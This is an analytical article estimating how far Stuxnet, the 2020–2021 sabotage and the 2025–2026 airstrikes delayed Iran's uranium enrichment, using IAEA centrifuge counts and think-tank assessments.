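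Forecasts of when Iran might have a bomb are a poor guide to what Stuxnet achieved, because they depend on what Iran's leaders decide as well as on how many centrifuges they have. In January 2011 the departing head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran might not have a nuclear weapon before 2015. Dawn reported that the new head of Israeli military intelligence soon contradicted him, saying that Iran could produce bombs within two years.

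In its February 2011 report, the Institute took a middle position. It called the effect of the attack "significant" and said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion. It also said that Stuxnet had not stopped or even delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Iran Times noted that PressTV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster, had quoted only the statement about the stock. The two findings are compatible because one is about centrifuges and the other about uranium. However, the claim that the stock's growth was not delayed at all is probably too strong, because the idle cascades would have produced some enriched uranium if they had been running.

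Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, came to a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Lindsay gave a reason for the small loss in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, who had argued that cyber weapons were transforming international security. The attack worked only as long as nobody noticed it, Lindsay wrote, so its designers had to limit the damage. He also thought the case counted against the idea that the internet gives weak states an advantage over strong ones, because Stuxnet required years of planning and reconnaissance on top of the expertise that American and Israeli agencies already had.

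Rebecca Slayton found that Stuxnet had probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and had been "relatively ineffective", according to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center. She was judging value for money, and a costly attack can still cause a real delay.

The inspectors' counts support Lindsay's claim of a temporary slowdown and the Institute's view that Stuxnet affected expansion more than the stock. Both methods give a delay of several months, most likely three to seven. The counts support a delay of a year at most, and only if nearly every uncertain point is settled in favour of a large effect. The estimate of no delay is also hard to defend, unless the machines in A26 would have failed anyway.

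### Did the attack help Iran?

Barzashka denied that Stuxnet had set Iran back and argued that it was "of net benefit to Iran" if Iran's government wanted a bomb or the ability to make one. She reasoned that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran would not otherwise have found, and that Iran then protected its nuclear sites more carefully, which made a similar attack harder. In her view, the world's belief that the program had suffered badly also left Iran free to make progress quietly. She also noted, as Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports, that Iran had more centrifuges after the malware was discovered and was enriching uranium to higher levels.

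Her strongest point is about security. Lindsay lists easy precautions that Iran had neglected, such as changing default passwords and fixing publicly known flaws in its software. Once researchers had discovered Stuxnet, Iran also got free expert analysis and software fixes from the world's security companies. But most of this benefit came from the discovery of the malware. If it had stayed hidden, Iran would have kept losing machines without learning why.

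Her other points are weaker. Iran was already adding centrifuges before the attack, so the increase afterwards doesn't show that the attack helped it. How far Iran enriches uranium is partly a political decision, so enriching it further doesn't prove that the plant had escaped damage. It also isn't clear that the world relaxed. The IAEA published the growth of the stock every quarter, newspapers estimated how many bombs it could make, and the Institute had said by February 2011 that the stock was still growing.

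Even if Iran benefited from Stuxnet, it had to do without much of module A26 for months. According to Physics Today, intelligence agencies objected to Barzashka's article, saying that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production. The inspectors' counts support this if Iran would otherwise have kept those cascades running.

The attack also used up parts that were hard to replace. By the Institute's 2011 estimate of Iran's materials, the 1,000 lost machines equaled between a fifth and a half of those Iran could otherwise still have added. Iran is now known to have exceeded that estimate, so the loss looks smaller.

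The psychological effects are harder to measure. The Institute concluded that only an insider could have supplied the malware's detail about Natanz, which went far beyond what the IAEA knew. Iran would therefore have had reason to suspect its own staff, and to fear that foreign agencies would discover any secret plant it tried to build. It would also have had less confidence in smuggled equipment. The Institute expected Iran to respond by making more of its own equipment, with delays and lower quality as a result. These were reasonable inferences, but the Institute had no direct evidence of how Iranian managers behaved. If Iran did turn to its own industry for this reason, the change may have partly made up for the early delays, because ten years later Iran could make most of what it had once had to smuggle.

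The remaining argument is that even a short delay gave diplomats more time. Talks in Geneva in December 2010 and Istanbul in January 2011 failed to bring the two sides closer. In November 2013, Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program temporarily. By then its low-enriched uranium had grown to 8,271 kg, almost ten times the 2008 figure. A delay of several months in 2010 is unlikely to have decided the outcome of talks three years later. It may have mattered more to Israel and the United States, which had not ruled out air strikes. In 2011, the Institute presented cyber attacks as an alternative to bombing, which it said most people expected to be "ineffectual or counterproductive".

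## What did the explosions of 2020 and 2021 destroy, and how fast did Iran rebuild?

In less than a year, saboteurs attacked three parts of Iran's centrifuge program. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked the building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Another in April 2021 cut the power to the underground plant at Natanz, and in June 2021 an attack damaged the workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. The blackout put more machines out of use than Stuxnet had, but within five months Iran was running as many cascades as before the blackout. Replacing the assembly building took more than two years, although it had contained no working cascades.

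### The assembly centre, July 2020

The Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center stood above ground at Natanz, near the pilot plant. Sarah Burkhard, a researcher at the Institute, said construction began in 2012, according to VOA's *Setback for Iran’s Nuclear Program After Mystery Fire at Centrifuge Assembly Site* (2020). Iran's spokesman said it began in 2013, in a statement carried by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Ali Akbar Salehi, who was again head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, opened the centre in June 2018, a month after the United States left the nuclear deal. Israel Hayom's *Iran launches new nuclear facility for centrifuge production* (2018) reported that Iran promised to run it within the deal's limits.

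Technicians at the centre assembled rotors for the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges, and Iran planned an annex for the motors. Albright and Burkhard put the centre's capacity at several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. Iran had so far used little of that capacity. In September 2020 the pilot plant held cascades of 164 IR-2ms, 156 IR-4s and 120 IR-6s, plus a few dozen test machines.

The explosion at the Natanz centrifuge assembly centre happened at about 2 a.m. on 2 July 2020. Iran's atomic energy organisation first described an incident at a shed under construction, but three days later it confirmed that the building was the assembly centre. In *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) examined satellite images from 4 and 5 July. They found signs of a single large detonation at the north-west corner, possibly with a crater,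 and judged the damage to the main hall probably irreparable. About three quarters of the hall was destroyed, according to *3/4 of Natanz Centrifuge Assembly Hall Destroyed*, a digest of the same research.

The explosion did not interrupt enrichment, because the working cascades were elsewhere, but it limited how many machines Iran could add. Before a rotor goes into a cascade, technicians check that each tube is round, straight and the right size. They join the tubes and bellows, then put the whole rotor on a rig that turns it slowly while probes measure how far it is from straight. Finally, they lower it into a casing in a concrete pit and spin it under vacuum at several speeds. Without these steps, a rotor may have a small imbalance that does no harm until the machine reaches a critical speed, by which time it is in a cascade with more than a hundred others.

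Losing the equipment for this work reduced the number of centrifuges Iran could add each month. Stuxnet broke existing centrifuges, so the delay it caused was roughly the number lost divided by the number Iran was adding each month. Suppose that after the explosion Iran wanted 1,000 new machines a year and could assemble only 300. It would be 700 short after one year and 1,400 short after two, even if no centrifuges broke. The delay would grow by about eight months for every year the equipment was missing.

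Iran had thousands of spare IR-1s in storage, but Burkhard knew of no second workshop like the assembly centre. She thought the centre's equipment would be hard to replace because its components were subject to export controls. An Iranian spokesman admitted that the explosion had destroyed or damaged "advanced equipment and precision measurement devices" and might slow the development of advanced centrifuges.

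### How long the replacement took

Forecasts of the delay varied widely. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported that Iranian officials spoke of months. In *Bad News* (The National Interest, 2020), Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expected Iran to need at least one to two years. Her reasons were the delicate measuring and balancing equipment, the raw materials Iran would have to buy abroad, and the difficulty of keeping a workshop dust-free inside a mountain. Takeyh, in *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?*, cited estimates of up to two years for bringing thousands of advanced machines into use. Albright and his colleagues wrote only that the loss would hold back mass deployment "for years to come".

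Iran opened an interim workshop in April 2021, nine months after the explosion. Albright and Burkhard thought it was probably in the half-basement of the administration building at Natanz, where Iran had assembled IR-1s before the deal. The official video showed 20 balancing rigs, at least three test pits and very few staff. From this and the number of machines Iran had installed, they estimated that the workshop could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred centrifuges a year, perhaps a tenth of the destroyed building's capacity.

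Iran chose to build the permanent replacement underground. Salehi announced in September 2020 that construction had begun "in the heart of the mountains" near Natanz, and satellite images pointed to a site south of the main plant. By June 2022 the excavators had run into unexpected problems, and American officials did not expect the centre to open that year or the next. Iran also moved advanced cascades from the pilot plant into the underground hall, as The National's *Iran completes move of first batch of advanced centrifuges underground* reported, and the move slowed production for a time.

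The IR-6 gives the best indication of the delay. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring 1,000 of them by late 2021. By late May 2022 Iran had installed about 545, compared with 120 in its largest IR-6 cascade in September 2020. That is an increase of about 20 a month, which fits the estimate for the interim workshop. Albright and Burkhard blamed the shortfall on the explosion. But Iran was also still changing the design, so it would have struggled to mass-produce the IR-6 even in an undamaged building. The video showed domed end caps where the 2015 version had flat ones, and bellows that looked like metal instead of carbon fibre.

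The number of older IR-2m centrifuges recovered much faster. Murphy (2021) reported for Reuters that the main plant had six cascades of them, up to 1,044 machines, by 21 April 2021. The interim workshop could not have assembled that many in its first weeks. Iran probably took most of them from storage, since it already had about 1,000 second-generation machines in 2013.

The explosion may therefore have held back mainly Iran's newest centrifuge model, for one to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2022) described a surge in advanced machines at the underground plant by November 2022, 28 months after the explosion. Either the interim workshop had grown or Iran was assembling machines somewhere else, because nobody expected the tunnel site to be ready so soon. Henderson (2021), in *Iran Nuclear Watchdog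 Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage*, thought Iran might have only just recovered fully by April 2021. Iran had reopened a workshop by then, but it could not assemble thousands of machines a year.

### The blackout of April 2021

On 10 April 2021, Iran's National Nuclear Technology Day, technicians at Natanz started up a full cascade of IR-6 centrifuges. Salehi said that Iran now had 16,500 SWU a year of enrichment capacity, more than before the 2015 deal, according to JNS's *A day before Natanz blast, Iran nuclear chief says centrifuges activated*. The next day an explosion cut power to the underground plant.

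Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, by Kim Zetter, describes what was known in the first days after the explosion. An intelligence source had told the New York Times that somebody smuggled an explosive device into the site and detonated it remotely, disabling both the main power distribution system and the emergency backup. Cutting only the main supply would have achieved little, because the backup would have kept the rotors turning. Fereydoun Abbasi, an Iranian member of parliament and former head of the atomic energy organisation, called the plan "very beautiful" for this reason.

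Abbasi also said that attackers had bombed an electricity tower near Natanz in 2011 without bringing it down. Iran then built a power plant inside the complex so that Natanz no longer depended on outside electricity. Iran Times (2021) reported that the 2021 bomb seemed to have been in that plant.

A centrifuge rotor needs power to stop safely, because the motor drive has to slow it through the critical speeds at which it shakes. Albright told Zetter that operators slow an IR-1 in stages and wait at each one until the rotor settles. Without electricity, friction alone slows the rotor, and it may spend far longer at a critical speed. The shaking then grows until the rotor scrapes the aluminium casing a few millimetres away and breaks up, which Albright compared to shrapnel going off.

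Broken rotors can cause more damage after they stop. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, explained that metal dust and fragments get into the pipes joining the centrifuges and are likely to break other machines. The pipes are too narrow to clean well, so Iran would have to replace them, which he called "a very time-consuming operation". Zetter's own version of The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* adds that the uranium gas would have solidified inside the rotors, a claim missing from the version her editors published. The omission seems wise, since an IR-1's normal wall pressure is well below the point where the gas solidifies, and it falls as the rotor slows.

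### How many machines did the blackout damage?

Iran at first reported no damage to centrifuges. Its officials later said they were replacing some, and Salehi insisted that the blackout had damaged only IR-1s. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Hot Air's *Iran nuclear-fuel production plummets after Natanz explosion* (2021), wrote of "potentially hundreds" of destroyed machines. Alireza Zakani, head of the parliament's research centre, gave the highest Iranian figure, saying on television that several thousand centrifuges were "damaged and destroyed".

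The inspectors' counts allow a better estimate. The table shows the number of cascades receiving uranium gas in the underground plant. The March figures come from Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, and the May figures from the IAEA (2021). The last two rows come from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021).

| Date | IR-1 cascades | IR-2m cascades | IR-4 cascades | Total |
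|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2021 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| 24 May 2021 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Late August 2021 | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| 13 November 2021 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

In May, half of Iran's 30 installed IR-1 cascades and half of its six installed IR-2m cascades were idle. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) concluded that the blackout had apparently destroyed all 18 idle cascades. That would be about 3,000 centrifuges, of which about 2,500 were IR-1s and 520 were IR-2ms.

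The figure for the IR-2m is doubtful. Only four IR-2m cascades were receiving gas at the end of March, and Iran was adding the fifth and sixth around the time of the blackout. Some of the IR-2m centrifuges that were idle in May may have been new machines that Iran had not yet started. An IR-2m should also survive a power cut more easily than an IR-1. Judging by the IR-6, which is largely a wider version of the IR-2m, the IR-2m has one bellows where the IR-1 has three, and a rotor with fewer joints passes through fewer critical speeds.

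The figure for the IR-1 is stronger, because all 30 cascades had been running two weeks before the blackout. It may still overstate the damage, since an idle cascade may contain many sound machines whose pipes need replacing. It could also understate the damage. Albright told The Jerusalem Post (*The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed*) that Iran had every incentive to feed gas into damaged cascades to make the plant look busy.

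The IAEA's equipment was still recording how many IR-1s Iran took out of storage to replace broken ones, but Iran had stopped sharing such recordings in February 2021, so inspectors could not use them to work out how many had broken. After the blackout, the inspectors also agreed, for safety and security reasons, to check the cascades without walking between them. About 2,500 IR-1s were out of use in May. Most of them had probably broken, since contaminated pipes alone would not explain why half the plant was idle six weeks later. A loss of only a few hundred machines does not fit these counts well.

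### Nine months or less than five?

News reports gave the delay as nine months, a figure the Jerusalem Post attributes to Israeli estimates. Heinonen thought this was too long. He said a custom-made transformer would take a few weeks to replace, and Iran could avoid the contaminated pipes by building new cascades in an empty part of the hall. He estimated that about 1,500 IR-2ms would match the capacity of all the lost IR-1s, and that the job would take six months if Iran had everything it needed.

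On 20 April, nine days after the explosion, state media reported that workers had replaced the damaged power cables and that several centrifuges were running, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By late August, 36 cascades were receiving gas, one more than before the blackout. By this count, Iran recovered in about four and a half months, half the time the press had forecast. In November, Albright and colleagues wrote that the number of IR-1 and IR-2m cascades in operation appeared to have almost fully recovered.

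Iran recovered so fast because it had spare centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred that its stocks were large enough to replace at least half of the centrifuges installed on the day of the explosion. According to The Jerusalem Post, Iran had about 13,000 IR-1s in storage under the 2015 deal.

Output also returned to its earlier level. The widely quoted fall from 525 kg to 273 kg of enriched uranium in a quarter describes the growth of Iran's whole stock, not production at the underground plant. The IAEA reported that the plant itself made about 227 kg between mid-February and 21 May (counting only the uranium in the gas). Albright noted that 54 of those days came before the explosion and 40 after it. Even if the plant had made nothing at all after the explosion, it could have averaged only 4.2 kg a day before it. In the autumn it made 339 kg in 69 days, or 4.9 kg a day. (It made even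 more per day in the summer, but part of its feed then was uranium that Iran had already enriched to 2%.)

The plant produced less in May than its number of working cascades would suggest. Based on the Institute's estimates for each centrifuge model, the cascades receiving gas on 24 May could do about 70% of the work of those running at the end of March, but the Institute found that the production rate had fallen by at least half. Some of the difference must come from the days when little or nothing was running, and some may come from cascades that Albright suspected were damaged.

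If output fell by half until late May and then rose steadily until the end of August, the plant lost roughly six weeks' production. In June 2021 the Institute estimated that Iran would need 2.3 months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with 1.75 months without the explosion. It called this a one-month delay, but its figures differ by just over half a month. By November the time needed had fallen to as little as three weeks, because Iran had built up stocks of uranium enriched to 20% and, in response to the blackout, to 60%.

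The blackout probably set Iran back by more than the four and a half months it took to repair the plant, because Iran was expanding it in April 2021. Iran had already told the IAEA that it planned to add 15 cascades to the original 30. In November it had still not installed five of the planned IR-1 cascades or the single IR-6 cascade. Workers could have been installing these over the summer instead of replacing broken IR-1s. The published counts do not show how much longer the setback was.

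### The parts workshop at Karaj, June 2021

The Karaj workshop, part of a complex named after Iran's centrifuge company TESA, made rotor tubes and bellows, which are among the hardest centrifuge parts to produce. Nobody has published a count of the machine tools it lost in June 2021.

Production seems to have stopped for about two months. Western diplomats said it resumed in late August and that by November the workshop had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges, which Iran installed at Fordow. The inspectors' counts fit this account. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports 166 IR-6s in one Fordow cascade on 9 November, and 13 more than before in a second.

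The inspectors could not check the workshop itself. The attack had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and that camera's recording unit and stored footage were missing. Iran removed the other three cameras. In September 2021 Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except at Karaj, and it refused them access twice more in October. Iran said its security services were investigating whether the "terrorists" had used the cameras in the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the idea, pointing out that the cameras were ordinary commercial models, which the agency checked on delivery and tracked from then on.

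Iran agreed in December to let the cameras back in, but soon moved the work elsewhere. On 19 January 2022 it told the IAEA that it would make rotor tubes and bellows in Isfahan instead (Sawt Beirut International, 2022). Karaj had stopped production and Isfahan had not yet started, according to *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2022). In April, Iran notified the agency that machines from Karaj would start work that day at another new workshop, at Natanz, according to The Media Line's *Iran Operating Centrifuge Parts Workshop at Natanz, IAEA Says*. At least some of the Karaj equipment must therefore have survived, and moving it may have interrupted production for as long as the attack did.

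The attack had a larger effect on monitoring. Iran had already stopped sharing its recordings in February, but the agency could hope to review them later as long as the cameras kept filming. There was no footage from Karaj after June. Albright and colleagues warned that Iran could be sending finished centrifuges to a secret store or even a secret plant, and that the gap might be impossible to close.

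### Capacity from 2020 to June 2025

The table combines the three declared enrichment plants. The September 2020 count comes from Stricker's article and the IAEA. The June 2025 count comes from Iran Watch, with the IR-4 figure found by subtraction. The 2021 rows include only machines receiving gas, and the April row assumes that the pilot plant had the same machines then as the IAEA saw there in late May. Capacity is calculated from the Institute's 2021 estimates for working cascades, which are 0.84 SWU a year for an IR-1 and 3.7 for an IR-4.

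| Date | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | IR-6 | Capacity (SWU a year) | 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 (installed) | 6,100 | 160 | 160 | 120 | 6,900 | none |
| Early April 2021 (working) | 6,100 | 730 | 310 | 200 | 10,000 | none |
| Late May 2021 (working) | 3,560 | 550 | 490 | 200 | 7,900 | 2.4 kg |
| November 2021 (working) | 5,770 | 1,080 | 520 | 210 | 11,800 | 17.7 kg |
| June 2025 (installed) | 7,260 | 7,060 | 3,700 | 3,260 | 57,000–63,000 | 440.9 kg |

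Albright and colleagues published their own figure of 12,400 SWU for November 2021, so the method is roughly right. The April 2021 figure is well below the 16,500 that Salehi claimed, probably because Iran quotes ideal outputs. The lower figure for June 2025 assumes that an IR-6 does only 3.5 SWU a year in practice. Both June 2025 figures are upper limits, since some installed machines were not running.

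Iran's enrichment capacity grew at least eightfold in under five years. About nine tenths of the growth came after November 2021, by which time Iran had recovered from the blackout, and nearly all of it came from advanced centrifuges. Iran added some 12,000 of these in three and a half years, or about 280 a month. The destroyed assembly centre could have made several thousand a year, which is a comparable rate, so Iran must have replaced the lost assembly capacity at some point, though nobody outside the country knows exactly when or where.

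### Sabotage or the end of the nuclear deal?

The 2015 deal would have prohibited this growth. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz, with 5,060 IR-1s, up to 3.67%, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. Those machines could do about 4,200 SWU a year, roughly 7% of Iran's capacity in June 2025. Before the first explosion, Iran had already begun enriching above 3.67%, in July 2019, and enriching at Fordow, that November.

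Iran also planned most of the underground plant's expansion before the blackout. In a notice dated 9 April 2021, which the IAEA (2021) received a day after the explosion, Iran announced six more IR-1 cascades. It had already announced six cascades of IR-2ms, two of IR-4s and one of IR-6s. Reuters, quoted in Shafaq News' *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (2021), described the machines started up in March as the latest of many steps to pressure President Biden over the deal.

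After the blackout, Iran notified the IAEA (2021) on 17 April that it planned four more IR-4 cascades. These would have held 696 machines with a capacity of about 2,600 SWU a year, around 5% of the growth in Iran's capacity between 2020 and 2025. President Rouhani presented Iran's new machines as an answer to the attack. Iran Times suspected that the government was using the attack as an excuse to replace old IR-1s with better models, hoping that European governments would object less. Another expansion, in June 2022, followed a censure by the IAEA's governing board, not an attack.

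Sabotage may also have encouraged the growth indirectly, by making it harder to revive the deal. The blackout came days after talks had begun in Vienna, and Albright thought the timing was meant to show Washington that Israel would not support a return to the old agreement. Some members of Iran's parliament wanted to break off the talks, but nine days after the blackout reports still described progress. The talks ultimately failed, and no one can say how much the attacks contributed. Whatever their effect, the deal needed reviving only because the United States had left it and Iran had then exceeded its limits.

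The effect of sabotage is clearest in Iran's production of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran began producing it on 17 April 2021, six days after the blackout, and described the decision as a response to the attack. But the size of the stockpile depended on the later expansion of production. In November 2021 Iran was producing 42 kg a year, and at that rate it would have needed more than ten years to accumulate the 440.9 kg it had in June 2025.

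## Did the open bombing of 2025 and 2026 achieve more than sabotage?

Bombing put far more centrifuges out of action than sabotage had. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. In October 2026 not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium again. But much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, and the bombing ended the inspections through which outsiders had learned what Iran possessed.

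### The strikes of June 2025

The 2025 bombing lasted from 13 to 24 June. Israel began it, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day, and Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The agency has therefore had to judge the damage mostly from commercial satellite images, which show wrecked buildings and craters but very little of the underground halls where most of the centrifuges stood.

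At Natanz, Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and the site's electricity supply. The IAEA, quoted in The Jerusalem Post (2025), listed the electrical losses as a substation, the main power building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. The agency had at that point seen no sign of a direct hit on the underground halls, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the BBC that the sudden loss of power had "in great probability" severely damaged or destroyed the centrifuges there. JNS (2025) put the number of those centrifuges at 15,000.

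The April 2021 blackout gives reason to doubt that a power cut alone would have wrecked all 15,000 machines, because about half of the cascades were receiving gas six weeks later. Advanced centrifuges, which should survive a power cut better than IR-1s, made up about two thirds of Iran's total by 2025. After the power cut, the United States also hit the main plant with ground-penetrating munitions on 22 June, as Grossi reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. The IAEA later found indications of direct impacts on the underground halls of both the main plant and the pilot plant.

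The damage at Fordow is less certain. Inspectors last visited on 10 June 2025, when the plant was producing uranium enriched to 5%, 20% and 60%. World Nuclear News reported that after the American attack, Grossi pointed to craters above the halls but said that nobody could yet assess the damage below. He expected it to be "very significant" because the bombs carried so much explosive and centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. His inference is sound, but no inspector has been inside to confirm it.

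The strikes at Isfahan damaged the plant that converted uranium into hexafluoride gas, the area where Iran made uranium metal, and three plants that made reactor fuel or its ingredients. Without the conversion plant, Iran would struggle to produce new feed for its centrifuges. But it had little immediate need for more, because its stock in June 2025 included about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5% and 2,400 kg enriched to 2%, all of it already hexafluoride gas.

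Reports differ on how badly the Isfahan tunnels were damaged. Reuters, in The Korea Times, described the network as apparently "largely unscathed", but the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) called it heavily damaged. The bombs may have blocked the entrances and left the chambers behind them intact. Grossi said in June 2025 only that the entrances appeared to have been hit.

The attackers also bombed the factories that could have made replacement centrifuges. They destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. The bombs hit Karaj and Isfahan within days of each other, so Iran could not simply shift the work from one to the other as it had after the sabotage of 2021.

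### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

The new war did little further damage to the enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and to other, non-nuclear buildings on the site. Iran reported several attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr nuclear power station, where satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The heavy water plant at Khondab, which had not operated since the 2025 strikes, suffered severe damage in late March. (Some reactors use heavy water, and Iran was building one of these nearby.)

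The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds the Karaj workshop, a plant at Ardakan that made uranium ore concentrate, and several sites linked to weapons work. The attackers seem to have turned from the centrifuges to the stages before and after enrichment, presumably because few centrifuges remained that they could find or reach. The Algemeiner ran a Reuters article on the IAEA's June reports under the headline *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, but the inspectors had so little information before and after the fighting that the comparison is weak evidence about the damage.

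The two sides agreed a ceasefire in June, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days later. Their memorandum required Iran to leave its nuclear sites as they were. On 8 July President Trump declared it over.

### What Iran had left in late 2026

Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA cannot verify this or say how much uranium or how many centrifuges Iran still has.

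Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. In February 2026, according to ThePrint, the IAEA and Western governments believed most of this stock was intact. In March, Grossi said "a bit more than 200 kg" was probably still in the Isfahan tunnels, with some at Natanz. The rest could be buried at Fordow, at Natanz in tunnels dating from 2007, or at Pickaxe Mountain, a newer tunnel complex nearby. The bombs may also have destroyed some of it.

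Even 200 kg is enough for about four weapons by the IAEA's standard. Raising it to 90% would take roughly 250 SWU if the waste still contained 20% uranium-235. By the Institute's estimates of the IR-6's output, a single cascade of 174 machines, the size Iran used at Fordow, could do this in three and a half to five months. That is less than 1% of the machines Iran had before the strikes. Iran would first have to dig out the uranium and assemble a working cascade without provoking another attack, but it would not need a plant nearly as large as the one it lost.

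Satellite images show some repairs. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports a CNN analysis of images from June and July 2026. At Parchin, a military site, workers had covered bomb holes and brought in concrete mixers. Construction vehicles were entering and leaving Pickaxe Mountain. CNN saw no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. Earlier in the year, however, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) had described regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and unexplained activity at Fordow and Natanz.

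In late November the Institute also reported rapid construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad, about 62 km from both Isfahan and Natanz, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش* (2026). The Institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

By then the talks had stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, the Hindustan Times reported. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. Vice President JD Vance had asked in October for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, but such a cut is hard to define when nobody outside Iran knows how much capacity is left.

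### Bombing and sabotage compared

| | Sabotage, 2009–2021 | Bombing, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges lost | About 1,000 around the end of 2009, and 2,500 to 3,000 in 2021 | All of the nearly 22,000 installed |
| Capacity lost | Under 5,000 SWU a year in total | 57,000–63,000 SWU a year at most |
| Enrichment stopped for | Days, or a few weeks at most | At least 16 months |
| Enriched uranium | Left untouched | Perhaps half or more of the 60% stock survived |
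| Inspections | Continued, but with a gap in the record at Karaj | Ended at every bombed site |
| Cost to the attackers | Years of secret preparation | Two open wars |

The bombing removed about twelve times as much enrichment capacity as all the known sabotage. This comparison slightly overstates the bombing's effect, because some of the installed machines were not running in June 2025. Iran also had far more capacity to lose by then, after several years of rapid growth.

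Duration is harder to compare. Iran recovered quickly from the 2021 blackout because it had spare IR-1s in storage, but nobody outside the country knows whether any spares survived in 2025. Iran would need more than four years to replace the advanced machines it lost at the rate it had reached before the strikes, about 280 a month, even with its workshops intact. It may also have chosen not to start again, since enriching uranium openly would invite more bombs. The 16 months without known enrichment therefore result from both the damage and the threat of further attacks, and the evidence does not separate the two. If the threat receded, Iran might recover faster than the scale of the destruction suggests.

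Iran's losses of skilled people also matter, and they are harder to count than its losses of machines. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's general conference in September 2025 that Iran's nuclear science was "entirely indigenous" and that neither strikes nor assassinations could destroy it, according to Press TV (2025). He had an interest in saying so, but Iran had learned to make most centrifuge parts itself by 2021. Its engineers had also replaced thousands of machines once already, though they would now have to do so without the workshops that the bombs destroyed.

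### The loss of inspections

The IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production by June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct the record. But its inspectors could still enter the declared plants almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), and could measure the uranium there, until the bombing in June 2025 ended both.

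In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran renounced the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about its uranium stock. By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into almost all the sites that had not been bombed. After the new war began, it admitted them only to Bushehr. By the agency's own standard, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month.

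*Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) called the June 2025 strikes a major blow to the nuclear program and to international verification. Sabotage had also harmed verification, but on a much smaller scale, when the attack on Karaj led Iran to remove the IAEA's cameras there. The loss of verification affects the attackers too. In 2021 Israel and the United States could learn from the IAEA's quarterly reports how many cascades had stopped and how many had restarted. Since June 2025 they have had to rely on satellite images and their own spies to learn whether another strike is needed and where.

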